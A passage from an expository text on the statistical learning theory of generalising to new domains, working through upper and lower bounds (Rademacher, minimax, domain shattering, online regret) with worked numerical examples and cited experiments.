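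New domains change the balance between fit and complexity. For linear predictors with weight norm up to $B$, the example-level penalty is $2B/\sqrt{mn}$, and Li and colleagues add a domain-level penalty of $2B/\sqrt n$.

### A worked example

This example uses linear predictors on inputs of length at most 1, with 10,000 training examples in all. The loss is a shifted ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as $yf(x)$ rises from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, so a predictor that always outputs 0 has a loss of one half. We assume that the lowest training loss at weight norm $B$ is $0.5e^{-B}$, so longer weight vectors fit better, with diminishing returns.

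For new examples from the training domains, the training loss plus the penalty is $0.5e^{-B}+0.02B$. This sum is lowest where the training loss falls as fast as the penalty rises, which happens when $0.5e^{-B}=0.02$, or $B\approx3.2$.

Now suppose that the 10,000 examples come from 100 domains and the predictor will face new ones. The domain-level penalty adds $0.2B$, and the sum of the training loss and the penalties is now lowest at $B\approx0.8$. If the examples come from only four domains, the domain-level penalty is $B$. The training loss never falls faster than 0.5 per unit of $B$, while the two penalties together rise by 1.02, so the sum is lowest at $B=0$, where the predictor ignores its input.

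| What the predictor will face | Best $B$ | Training loss | Complexity penalties | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples, same domains | 3.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| New domains, $n=1{,}000$ | 1.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| New domains, $n=100$ | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| New domains, $n=4$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In this example, the best $B$ is zero with up to 17 domains. With four or fewer domains, it is zero for every dataset if $B/\sqrt n$ is used in place of the complexity. The loss changes no faster than the output, and one unit of weight changes the output by at most 1, so the training loss can fall by at most 1 per unit of $B$. When $n\le4$, the penalty $2B/\sqrt n$ rises by at least 1 per unit of $B$.

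PACS has three training domains, so minimising the bound literally would mean choosing a classifier that ignores the image. That would be a mistake, because in the experiments of Li and colleagues, linear classifiers that use the image assign about 74 per cent of PACS images to the correct one of seven categories.

The tighter bound by Blanchard and colleagues has only the domain-level penalty, but this hardly changes the example. With 100 domains, the best $B$ is 0.92 instead of 0.82.

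The theorem holds for a class fixed in advance, so choosing $B$ after seeing the data loosens the bound slightly. To compare 100 candidate values of $B$, one can apply the theorem to each with a hundredth of the allowed failure probability. At $\delta=0.05$, this makes the confidence terms about 50% larger. The increase is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which $B$ gives the smallest bound.

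### How large the guarantee is

The domain-level confidence term in the 2022 theorem is $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. At $\delta=0.05$, which corresponds to an overall confidence of 90 per cent, it is about 2.35 for three domains and 0.41 for 100. It falls to 0.1 only at about 1,660 domains.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that classical bounds, including those based on Rademacher complexity, are often vacuous. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) calls a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing, which is a stricter standard than requiring the bound to be below the largest possible loss.

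In the worked example with 100 domains, the full bound at the best $B$ is $0.40+0.41+0.04=0.85$. This is below 1 but fails the stricter standard, because a predictor that always outputs 0 has a guaranteed loss of 0.5 without any data. The full bound drops below 0.5 only at about 500 domains.

This number is partly the result of a loose proof. At 95 per cent confidence, the confidence term in the older bound by Blanchard and colleagues is 0.71 for three domains and falls to 0.1 at 150 domains. With that bound, the worked example needs just over 100 domains to beat the constant predictor.

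No proof can remove the rest without further assumptions, for the same reason as in the counterexample to the 2024 bound. If a predictor is always right in 37 per cent of domains and always wrong in the others, it is right in all three training domains with probability slightly above 5 per cent. Its training error is then 0, but its average error across all domains is 0.63. Any margin that holds with 95 per cent confidence for three domains must therefore be at least 0.63.

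Checking a finished predictor takes fewer domains. If it is tested on domains not used in training, the complexity penalty disappears, because the predictor does not depend on them. If it makes no errors on $n$ such domains, an inequality in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives a sharp upper limit of $1-\delta^{1/n}$ on its transfer risk, with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95 per cent confidence, 29 domains bring this limit below 0.1. Gastpar and colleagues note that a validation set gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises, while a good bound would predict its behaviour under many conditions.

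### What a vacuous bound can still suggest

Adding 2.35 to a curve makes every value on it useless as a guarantee, but does not change where the curve is lowest. A vacuous bound can therefore still suggest hypotheses to test experimentally, such as that adding domains helps more than adding examples per domain, or that simpler model classes perform better in new domains.

A vacuous bound cannot show that a particular predictor will work. It is also a poor guide to how simple the class should be, because the best $B$ depends on the constants in the penalty. If the real gap with 100 domains were a tenth of the two penalties, the best $B$ in the worked example would be 3.1 instead of 0.8.

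Even on a single distribution, ranking networks by complexity can put them in the wrong order. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports that many of the complexity measures in published bounds correlate negatively with generalisation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives examples of linear classifiers and neural networks with a small true error for which bounds of this kind are provably close to vacuous, even after excluding every predictor that the training algorithm would never choose. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports non-vacuous bounds for three simple classifiers on a news dataset of 100,000 examples, but all three bounds are far above the test error.

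Gastpar and colleagues proved a limit on how accurately any formula can estimate the true risk using only the training set, the learned predictor and the class of predictors. The limit depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If $d$ is large and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, no such formula can reliably come within about $1/8$ of the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution, even if some predictor in the class makes no errors. Any such formula fails for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the proof. Gastpar and colleagues think this result applies to Rademacher bounds for large neural networks, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

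The result also applies to new domains when each one consists of a single example repeated $m$ times. In that case, $n$ domains provide only as much information as $n$ examples, so the limit holds whenever $n\le d/2$. The VC dimension $d$ of a linear classifier is roughly its number of input features, so a classifier with several hundred features would need hundreds of domains to avoid the limit without assumptions about the algorithm or the environment.

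### Is the best model for new domains simpler?

Li and colleagues infer from the extra penalty that the best model for new domains should be less complex than the best model for the training domains. Gouk and colleagues make the stronger claim that a lower-complexity model "is better" for held-out domains. They conclude that when only covariate shift is known to hold, the best course is to restrict complexity strongly through regularisation. Wang and colleagues also interpret their bound as showing that distribution shift adds a further complexity penalty.

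As a statement about the bounds, the inference is correct. Let $g(B)$ be the training loss plus the example-level penalty, and let $h(B)$ be the domain-level penalty, which rises with $B$. If $B_1$ minimises $g$ and $B_2$ minimises $g+h$, then

$$g(B_1)\le g(B_2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g(B_2)+h(B_2)\le g(B_1)+h(B_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $h(B_2)\le h(B_1)$, so $B_2\le B_1$. The extra penalty can only move the lowest point of the bound towards simpler classes.

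The value of $B$ that minimises an upper bound on the risk need not minimise the risk itself. If the 100 domains in the worked example are identical, new domains are no harder than old ones, and the same $B$ is best for both. The bound still includes the penalty $0.2B$ and has its minimum at $B=0.8$. The average risk at that value is at least about 0.20, since the training loss is 0.22 and the example-level gap is at most 0.02 on average. The average risk at $B=3.2$ is at most 0.08, so choosing $B$ to minimise the bound for new domains would more than double the loss.

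When the domains do differ, proving that one predictor beats another requires an upper bound on its risk that is below a lower bound on the other's. The symmetrisation argument also works in reverse, so the same penalties limit how far the risk can fall below the training loss. With 100 domains and no confidence terms, the average risk is between 0.04 and 0.40 at $B=0.8$ and between 0 and 0.73 at $B=3.2$. These ranges overlap, so either predictor could be the better one.

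The two-line argument above also applies when $g(B)$ is the actual risk on the training domains of the predictor trained with norm $B$, and $h(B)$ is its actual extra loss on new domains. If $h$ rises with $B$, the best $B$ for new domains cannot be larger than the best one for the training domains. The theorem shows only that an upper limit on $h$ rises. The extra loss itself could stay at zero, as it does with identical domains, or fall, for example when only a richer class contains a rule that works in every domain. To find out whether it rises, one has to measure both risks over a range of complexities, as Li and colleagues did with linear classifiers, or make assumptions about how domains differ.

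### From the average domain to a single one

A hospital that installs a classifier cares about its own patients, not about the average over all hospitals. The theorem by Li and colleagues for a single new domain rests on the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also called Cantelli's. If a predictor's risk varies across domains with variance $V$, then with probability at least $1-\kappa$ a new domain $P$ satisfies

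$$L_P(f)\;\le\;L_E(f)+\sqrt{\frac{1-\kappa}{\kappa}\,V}.$$

The paper replaces the unknown variance with the transfer risk, which is at least as large because a risk between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. The proof starts by wrongly equating the variance of one domain's risk with the variance of an average over $n$ domains, but the conclusion holds. If the transfer risk is at most $A$, the limit on the risk in one new domain is $A+u$, where $u=\sqrt{A(1-\kappa)/\kappa}$. For $A=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.2$, this limit is about 0.50, while Markov's inequality gives 0.25.

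Markov's inequality gives the smaller limit whenever $A+u$ is below 1, because its limit $A/\kappa$ equals $A+u^2$, and $u^2$ is smaller than $u$ when $u$ is below 1. The sharper estimate $V\le A(1-A)$, valid for $A\le\tfrac12$, does not help, because it gives a smaller limit than Markov's inequality only when $\kappa<A$, and then both limits exceed 1.

Markov's inequality gives the tightest limit possible from the average alone. For example, a predictor with a risk of 0.25 in one fifth of domains and 0 in the rest has a transfer risk of 0.05 and reaches that limit.

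With a transfer risk of 0.05 and $\kappa=0.2$, Cantelli's inequality gives a tighter upper limit than Markov's if the standard deviation of the risk across domains is known to be below 0.1. At a standard deviation of 0.05, Cantelli's limit is 0.15. If a predictor has the same risk in every domain, the variance is zero and the bound on the average risk holds for each domain.

Li and colleagues warn that a small variance on the training domains does not guarantee a small variance across the environment. For example, the predictor described earlier has a risk of 0.02 in nine domains out of ten and 0.5 in the tenth. With probability 0.73, its risk is 0.02 in all three training domains, so the observed risks do not vary.

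The bound, which the paper calls worst-case, excludes a share $\kappa$ of the domains, and these may be the worst ones. With $A=0.05$, both limits exceed 1 well before $\kappa$ falls to zero, so they are uninformative about the worst 5 per cent of domains.

The limit $A+u$ rises with $A$, so any regularisation strength that minimises the average-case bound also minimises the worst-case bound. Li and colleagues infer that a strategy that works well on average should also work in the worst case, and that one procedure for choosing the strength can serve both goals.

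The claim about the two bounds is true, but the inference about actual performance fails for the same reason as before. The predictor with risks of 0.02 and 0.5 has a lower transfer risk than the one with a risk of 0.1 everywhere (0.068 against 0.1), but a higher worst-case risk (0.5 against 0.1). With the true variances and $\kappa=0.2$, Cantelli's inequality gives about 0.36 for the first predictor and 0.1 for the second, which ranks their worst cases correctly. Replacing the variance by the mean discards the information that distinguishes them. The theorem therefore does not imply that the best strengths for the average and the worst domain are similar, although they were in the paper's experiments with linear classifiers.

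### Meeting a target on most domains

Another approach is to set a target and count the domains that miss it. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) does this for predictors that can return several labels at once, such as two possible diagnoses. A domain counts as a success if, for every label, the returned set includes that label in more than, say, 90 per cent of the cases where it is correct. The goal is for only a small share of new domains to fail, while keeping the sets as small as possible, since a predictor that always returns every label never fails.

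Classical theory carries over because success or failure on a domain is a 0–1 loss that treats the whole domain as one example. Tsibulsky and colleagues define a domain-level VC dimension as the largest number of domains on which the class can produce every pattern of successes and failures. They prove that this dimension is finite if and only if, in every environment, the share of failures on the training domains reliably approaches the share in the environment. Their main theorems assume that each domain's distribution is fully known.

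For linear predictors, the dimension is at most twice the number of labels with one input feature, but infinite with two or more. The proof places the domains on a circle divided into many small slots. A linear classifier through the centre accepts half the circle, and each small turn adds one slot and drops another. Each domain's probability can be assigned to slots so that the turning classifier produces every pattern in succession.

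This seems to conflict with the Rademacher bound, which covers linear predictors in any number of dimensions without such an assumption. The results differ because of the sharp threshold. In the construction with ten domains and a 90 per cent target, the failing domains miss the target by less than 0.00002, and their average losses are almost identical to those of the successful domains, but they still count as failures.

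A margin removes these near-ties. Take an ordinary predictor and a Lipschitz loss, and count a new domain as a failure if its risk exceeds $\gamma$, but a training domain already if its risk exceeds $\gamma-w$. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between these two values changes at most $1/w$ times as fast as the risk. Talagrand's lemma and the classical bound then show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of failures among new domains is at most the share among training domains plus

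$$\frac{2}{w}\,\mathfrak R^{E}_{n}(\ell\circ F)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For linear predictors with $B=1$, $w=0.2$ and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 0.35 with 1,000 domains and 0.11 with 10,000. Unlike Markov's inequality, this argument can give a small failure share even when the average risk is not small.

Tsibulsky and colleagues keep the sharp threshold and restrict the domains instead. They assume that the inputs with a given label follow a Gaussian distribution in every domain, with the same covariance up to a scaling factor. For $k$ features and $c$ labels, it is then enough to have a number of training domains of order

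$$\frac{c^2\,(k+\ln(c/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every linear predictor that meets the target on all training domains then misses it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new domains. For two labels, ten features, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the expression is about 5,500, not counting an unspecified constant.

This theorem does not apply to their experiments, which use neural networks and real data. They compared ordinary ERM with two methods that return sets of labels. Robust conformal prediction takes a trained classifier, finds a score threshold for each training domain that meets the target there, and returns every label that passes at least one of these thresholds. SET-COVER, their own method, trains the network to keep sets small while meeting the target in every training domain. The table shows the share of unseen domains with at least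 90 per cent recall for every label, and the brackets show the typical number of labels returned.

| Data and domains | Possible labels | ERM | Robust conformal | SET-COVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans, by patient | 2 | 63% (1) | 93% (1.79) | 71% (1.05) |
| Satellite images, by area and year | 3 | 8% (1) | 43% (1.17) | 72% (1.10) |
| Wildlife photographs, by location | 3 | 71% (1) | 86% (2.00) | 82% (1.01) |

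The gain is largest on the satellite images, where returning a second label for about one image in ten raises the share of successful domains from 8 to 72 per cent. This result varies widely between runs. On the tumour scans, the method with the highest success rate usually returns both "tumour" and "no tumour", which is of little use to a doctor. SET-COVER almost always gives a single answer there, but it misses the target for more than a quarter of new patients.

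## Lower bounds: how far any method could beat plain training

The excess-risk bound for ERM limits how badly plain training can do, but another algorithm might still need far fewer domains. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, most of which use the domain labels that ERM ignores. Ruling out a large improvement requires a lower bound, an inequality that holds for every learning algorithm. Gouk and colleagues proved one for covariate shift and concluded that no method can do substantially better than ERM.

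### A game between a learner and an opponent

A useful lower bound cannot concern one fixed environment. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same predictor has no excess risk in an environment where that predictor happens to be the best in the class. Theorists therefore set up a game. A learner commits to an algorithm $A$. An opponent who knows $A$ then picks an environment $E$ from an agreed set $\mathcal E$, and the learner pays its average excess risk there. The minimax excess risk is the amount paid when both sides play as well as possible:

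$$M=\inf_{A}\;\sup_{E\in\mathcal E}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_S\,L_E(A(S))-\min_{f\in F}L_E(f)\Big\}.$$

Here $S$ is a training set with $n$ domains and $m$ examples per domain, and "inf" means the greatest lower bound. An algorithm that always returns the same predictor does badly in this game, because the opponent picks an environment where another predictor is much better.

Gouk and colleagues let $\mathcal E$ contain every environment with covariate shift. Write $\bar{\mathfrak R}_N$ for the largest empirical Rademacher complexity that $F$ has on any $N$ inputs. For predictors with outputs $\pm1$ and the zero–one loss, their Theorem 4 is

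$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\bar{\mathfrak R}_{2mn}+\bar{\mathfrak R}_{2n}}{2}-\frac{\bar{\mathfrak R}_{mn}+\bar{\mathfrak R}_{n}}{4}.$$

### Coin-toss labels and repeated examples

The proof starts with a single distribution and $N$ training examples. The opponent lists $2N$ inputs, labels each by a coin toss, and draws examples uniformly from the list. A predictor's agreement is again the average of label times prediction, here over the whole list.

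The best predictor in the class is chosen using all $2N$ labels, so its agreement averages to the Rademacher complexity on those inputs. The learner has seen at most $N$ of the labels. The others are coin tosses independent of what it has seen, so they add nothing to its agreement on average. On the inputs it has seen, which make up at most half the list, it can fit the labels no better than the class can fit $N$ random signs. Its agreement is therefore at most $\tfrac12\bar{\mathfrak R}_N$ on average, and its shortfall against the best predictor is at least $\bar{\mathfrak R}_{2N}-\tfrac12\bar{\mathfrak R}_N$. Since this holds on average over the coin tosses, at least one labelling gives a shortfall that large.

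The opponent then has two ways to turn this into a problem with many domains:

- In one family of environments there is only a single domain. All $mn$ examples are then ordinary independent draws, and the argument applies with $N=mn$. This gives the part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{mn}$.
- In the other family, every domain consists of one labelled input repeated $m$ times. The learner holds $mn$ examples but only $n$ pieces of information, so the argument applies with $N=n$ and gives the $1/\sqrt n$ part. Each input keeps its label wherever it appears, so this is still covariate shift.

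Gouk and colleagues average the two results with equal weights to get the theorem.

### The constants

The printed formula is twice as large as the proof supports. The error rate is $(1-\text{agreement})/2$, so the excess risk is half the shortfall in agreement, but the appendix omits this factor of one half.

A small case confirms that the halving matters. Suppose there are two inputs, a class with all four labellings, one training domain and one example. Every complexity in the formula is 1, so the printed bound is one half. Now suppose the learner repeats the label it saw for that input and guesses the label of the other input. After seeing the first input, it gives the second the same label, and after seeing the second, it gives the first the opposite label. For any true labelling, exactly one of these two guesses is wrong. If both inputs are equally common, the learner errs on a quarter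 of new cases, and no other choice by the opponent, including noisy labels, makes its excess risk larger. The halved formula gives one quarter.

For a class whose complexity is $c/\sqrt N$, the bounds are easy to compare:

| Quantity | In general | $c=5$, $n=1{,}000$, $m=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for ERM | $c\,(1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n)$ | 0.174 |
| Lower bound for any method, as printed | $0.10\,c\,(1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n)$ | 0.018 |
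| Lower bound for any method, halved | $0.05\,c\,(1/\sqrt{mn}+1/\sqrt n)$ | 0.009 |
| Halved, repeated examples only | $0.10\,c/\sqrt n$ | 0.016 |

The rates match in every row, but the constants differ by a factor of about 10 as printed and 19 after the correction. The last row recovers most of the loss. The opponent gains nothing by averaging over two families when one is worse for the learner. Repeated examples are always at least as bad for the learner because they carry less information, so single-domain environments add nothing to the lower bound.

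A tenfold gap between the bounds on risk corresponds to a much larger gap in the number of domains needed. Suppose $c=5$, examples are plentiful in every domain, and the target is an average excess risk of 0.05. The lower bound shows that any method needs at least about 107 domains to guarantee this in every environment, while the upper bound shows that 10,000 are enough for ERM. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that needs only 200, which would be a great improvement on ERM's guarantee.

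The lower bound is stronger when there are very few training domains. If the class can label any $2n$ inputs in every possible way, both complexities in the last row's argument equal 1, and the excess risk is at least one quarter however large $m$ is. With three training domains, as in PACS, this bound applies to any class that can label six inputs arbitrarily. The opponent uses six equally likely domains, each containing one repeated image. The learner sees at most three of these images in training, so it has to guess the labels of at least three.

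### What a better method would have to know

"No method can substantially beat ERM" thus concerns rates in the worst environment. Taken literally, a hard environment in the blood laboratory would be a strange population in which all of a patient's cells are identical and their label is unrelated to that of any other patient's cells. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest environments may be of no practical interest, and they repeat the analysis for two narrower sets of environments in which domains resemble each other. The opponent may also choose a different environment for each algorithm, so two methods with the same worst case can perform very differently in real hospitals.

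The theorem does not limit the gains from true knowledge about the environment, because such knowledge removes environments from the opponent's list or predictors from the class. For linear classifiers, $c$ grows roughly as the square root of the number of input features. Someone who knows that only 4 of 400 features matter can cut $c$ tenfold and, by the upper bound, needs a hundredth of the domains. This gain comes from choosing a better class, and the training procedure can still be ERM.

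*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (Ruan, Dubois and Maddison, 2022) proves a related result about what a learner can achieve without such knowledge. The result covers methods that first learn a representation, a summary of each input, and then train a predictor on it. It assumes unlimited data from one training domain. The baseline is a constant representation, which maps every input to the same value, so a predictor trained on it can only return the most common label. If a representation learned from the training domain beats this baseline on some new domain with unfamiliar inputs, it does worse than the baseline on infinitely many other new domains.

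The proof in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* constructs a domain where a learned predictor does worse than a constant one. Suppose the training photos show more dogs than cats, so the constant predictor always predicts "dog". If the learned representation is useful on new inputs, it must change the prediction for at least one of them, for instance to "cat" for a certain sketch. A new domain can then consist of 90 per cent copies of this sketch, labelled "dog", and 10 per cent photos from the training domain. The learned predictor is wrong on at least 90 per cent of this domain, while the constant predictor is wrong on at most 10 per cent. The covariate shift assumption allows this domain because the training photos don't determine the sketch's label.

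This counts bad domains without weighting them by probability. If training and test domains come from the same environment, mislabelled sketches of this kind may almost never occur, and a learned representation can be far better on average than a constant one. The result still rules out a method that wins on every conceivable target domain without information about that domain.

Ruan and colleagues take the missing information from an outside source, CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. The text describes photos and sketches in similar words, which pushes their representations together. The representations they built on CLIP gave the best published results at the time on DomainBed, a standard suite of benchmarks for domain generalisation.

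### Unlimited data from too few domains

The repeated-example environments might suggest that more varied data within each domain would solve the problem. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, proved a lower bound for learners who know each training domain completely. Behind their environment is a hidden string of labels. Each domain has its own random string of bits, and the learner has to infer the hidden one from the strings of the $n$ training domains. A number $h$ between 0 and 1 sets how lopsided the random bits must be: at $h=0$ they may be fair coins, and at $h=1$ they are certain. With $k$ possible inputs, a class that can label all of them arbitrarily and enough domains ($n$ at least the VC dimension), the minimax excess risk is at least

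$$c'\,\min\!\Big(\frac{k-1}{nh},\;\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}\Big)$$

for some constant $c'$. When $h$ is small, the square root applies, and reaching an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of domains of order $k/\varepsilon^2$. When $h$ is near 1, order $k/\varepsilon$ remains necessary.

The repeated-example trick gives bounds of the same kind more directly, because any lower bound for $n$ ordinary examples also applies to $n$ domains that each repeat one example.

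Wang, Wu and Zhang attribute the disappointing record of domain generalisation methods to benchmarks with too few domains. The seven DomainBed datasets have between three and six domains each. The datasets in WILDS, a collection drawn from practical applications, have between 5 and 120,084, though most have fewer than 350. The theorem cannot show that any particular number is too small, because $c'$ is unspecified and real domains need not resemble the construction. Their experiments are more informative on this point.

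They used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so no rule based on the digit's shape can be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Colour also predicts the label, to a degree that differs between domains, and in the test domain it is useless. Accuracy there rose steadily with the number of training domains:

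| Training domains | ERM | MLDG | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| 10 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 66.9% |
| 30 | 73.3% | 73.9% | 71.1% |
| 192 | 74.4% | 74.6% | 72.9% |

MLDG and invariant risk minimisation are designed for new domains. MLDG simulates the shift by holding out some training domains, and invariant risk minimisation is meant to find features whose link to the label is stable across domains. Increasing the number of domains from 4 to 192 improved plain training (ERM) by 7.4 percentage points, while switching from ERM to MLDG at 192 domains added 0.2 points.

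ERM's distance from the 75 per cent ceiling shrank from 2.7 points with 10 domains to 0.6 with 192, a factor of 4.3, close to the 4.4 that a $1/\sqrt n$ rate predicts. The agreement is partly luck, since the fall from 4 to 10 domains was steeper than that rate predicts. The test was also easy for ERM because the training domains favour each colour equally often in the long run, so the misleading signal cancels in the pooled data once there are enough domains.

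A follow-up by Zheng (2026), *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, calculates that the number of examples needed per domain falls as domains are added, down to a floor. That floor comes from an upper bound, so the proof requires it, but it may not be necessary for learning. When domains are drawn at random, ERM approaches the best predictor in the class as domains are added, even with one example from each.

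### Counting the domains a class can tell apart

All these lower bounds concern the average over domains and use the worst environment for a given class. Dwork and colleagues instead seek a predictor whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ on nearly every new domain, and they measure difficulty by a quantity that depends jointly on the class $F$ and the family $\mathcal G$ of possible domains.

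The domain shattering dimension $D$ is the size of the largest set of domains that the class $F$ shatters, for a fixed threshold $\tau$ and margin $\alpha$. The class shatters a set if, for every way of dividing the set into "good" and "bad" domains, some predictor in $F$ has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ on all the good ones and above $\tau$ on all the bad ones. With $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, shattering two hospitals takes four predictors: one with an error below 0.2 in both, one with an error above 0.3 in both, and two with an error below 0.2 in one hospital and above 0.3 in the other, one for each order.

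Tsibulsky and colleagues found that with a sharp threshold instead of a margin, linear classifiers with two features can shatter any number of domains. With a margin $\alpha$, the number of shattered domains $D$ is at most of order $d\ln(1/\alpha)$ for a class of VC dimension $d$, and some classes reach that order. Even classifiers that put a single cut-off on a number, which have VC dimension 1, can shatter four domains at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001, using the construction by Dwork and colleagues.

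For the upper bound, Dwork and colleagues assume that some predictor in the class has an error sufficiently below $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, and that each training domain has enough examples for accurate error estimates. The learner picks the predictor whose worst error over the training domains is smallest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which it exceeds $\tau$ is then at most of order

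$$\frac{D\ln^2 n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$, whereas the excess-risk bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The faster rate comes from assuming that some predictor never fails. A predictor that fails often is then easy to rule out, because it would have to succeed on all $n$ random domains to remain a candidate.

The lower bound is of order $(D+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which differs from the upper bound by a factor of $\ln^2 n$. To prove it, Dwork and colleagues pair each shattered domain with a twin. The twin mixes cases that every predictor in $F$ gets right with cases from the original domain whose labels are flipped, in proportions that prevent any predictor from doing well on both domains. The opponent secretly picks one domain from each pair and makes the chosen domains rare. If a learner sees neither domain of a pair in training, it can only guess which one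 the opponent picked.

The lower bound requires adding the twins to the family of domains, and it holds for a stricter error threshold than the upper bound. With $\tau=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.1$, it applies to learners that must keep their error below about 0.22, while the upper bound guarantees 0.3.

The extra domains are necessary because $D$ can overstate the difficulty. Suppose no input occurs in more than one domain, and the learner knows the family in advance. The learner can then combine the best rule for each domain into one predictor and needs no training domains, even though $D$ may be very large.

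The complexity of the class alone can be even more misleading. In an example from the paper, all predictors in $F$ give the same answers on one part of the input space and differ widely elsewhere, and every domain lies within the part where they agree. The VC dimension can be arbitrarily large, but the learner needs no domains, since all predictors have the same error on each domain. The Rademacher complexities in the upper bounds are zero in this example, because they use only inputs that the environment supplies. The complexities in Theorem 4 range over all conceivable inputs, so they can be close to 1.

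Data-based complexity fails in a different case, when all domains are identical and the class contains every classifier. The complexity on one example per domain is then as high as possible, but the domain shattering dimension is at most 1, because no predictor can have both low and high error on the same distribution.

The change of goal also changes the ranking of algorithms, because ERM's near-optimality applies to average risk. Dwork and colleagues compare a predictor with an error of 0.3 in every domain with one that has an error of 0 in half the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. If the goal is an error of at most 0.3 everywhere, that choice fails in half the domains, however much data ERM receives. A learner that minimises the worst error across domains selects the first predictor and meets the goal.

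### When an opponent picks the domains

So far, the opponent has chosen an environment, and the domains were then drawn at random. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) lets the opponent choose every domain. In each round, the learner commits to a predictor, the opponent presents a domain, and the learner's loss is the predictor's risk on that domain. After $t$ rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight. The opponent may present any mixture of a fixed set of distributions, such as 70 per cent photos and 30 per cent sketches. The paper calls this interpolation.

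In this game, ERM plays the predictor with the lowest total risk on the domains seen so far. For example, suppose a parameter $\beta$ has risk $(\beta-a)^2$, where the opponent picks $a$ between 0 and 1 for each domain. ERM then plays the average of the past values of $a$. After $t$ domains, a new one can move this average by at most about $1/t$, so ERM's choice is never far from the best parameter with the new domain included. Its total regret after $t$ domains is at most $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1t$, which is about 7.5 for 1,000 domains.

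Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid regret of order $\ln t$ if each domain's risk is strongly convex (curved upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola) and the opponent can always find a domain that pulls the parameters away from their current values. ERM therefore has the best possible rate. In the example, their lower bound is $\tfrac1{32}\ln t$, about 0.2 after 1,000 domains, so the constants in the upper and lower bounds are again far apart. Zero–one loss and neural networks do not meet the convexity condition.

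Rosenfeld and colleagues also study extrapolation, in which the weights still add up to 1 but may be slightly negative, say 1.2 times the risk on photos minus 0.2 times the risk on sketches. An opponent who reacts to the learner's moves can force any algorithm's regret to grow in proportion to $t$. If the opponent has to fix the whole sequence in advance, regret of order $\sqrt t$ is still unavoidable. A version of ERM with random noise added to its objective achieves this rate, but only if it can solve a computationally hard optimisation problem in every round. They add that domains are rarely chosen to hurt the learner in practice, so a good algorithm should usually do better than these guarantees.

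*Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026), the main follow-up from that year, gives the opponent the most freedom. Its motivating example is hospitals that train a diagnostic tool for remote communities with no data of their own. The opponent picks all $n$ training domains and the target, with no assumed link between them, so an absolute guarantee is impossible. Instead, the learner is compared with every predictor in the class whose error is at most $b$ on all training domains. On any target, its error must not exceed that of the worst such predictor by more than $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is strong if the training domains are informative, because all these predictors then do well on the target, and it is empty otherwise.

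Suppose some predictor has an error of at most $a<b$ on every training domain, and let $d$ be the VC dimension. For the hardest classes, the total number of labelled examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\;n\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big).$$

The factor $n$ arises because a bad predictor may fail in just one hospital, so the learner has to examine every one thoroughly. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu then enlarge the collection to include predictors that fail in up to a share $\gamma$ of the training domains, which replaces $n$ with $1/\gamma$. With 1,000 hospitals and 1 per cent allowed to fail, the factor drops from 1,000 to 100, and it stays at 100 if the number of hospitals grows to a million. If a predictor fails in more than 1 per cent of hospitals, its failures will show up in a random selection of them, so the learner can leave most hospitals unexamined.

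When domains are drawn at random from an environment, the same idea reduces the labelled examples needed for the 2025 guarantee from order $nd$ to order $d$, for fixed accuracy targets. It doesn't reduce the number of domains needed, which must still grow with the domain shattering dimension. It also adds $\gamma$ to the share of new domains that may fail.

In the worst case, labelled cases from the target community do not reduce the data needed from the hospitals until there are on the order of $(d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ of them. With that many, the community could train a model on its own cases alone.

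## What is gained by assuming that domains resemble each other

The upper bound for new domains requires all domains to be independent draws from one environment, but it holds however much they differ. Because the bound is this general, its penalty shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, even if all the domains happen to be nearly alike. Someone who knows that they are alike can often use a smaller penalty, and can sometimes also drop the assumption of random draws.

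### Where independent draws fail

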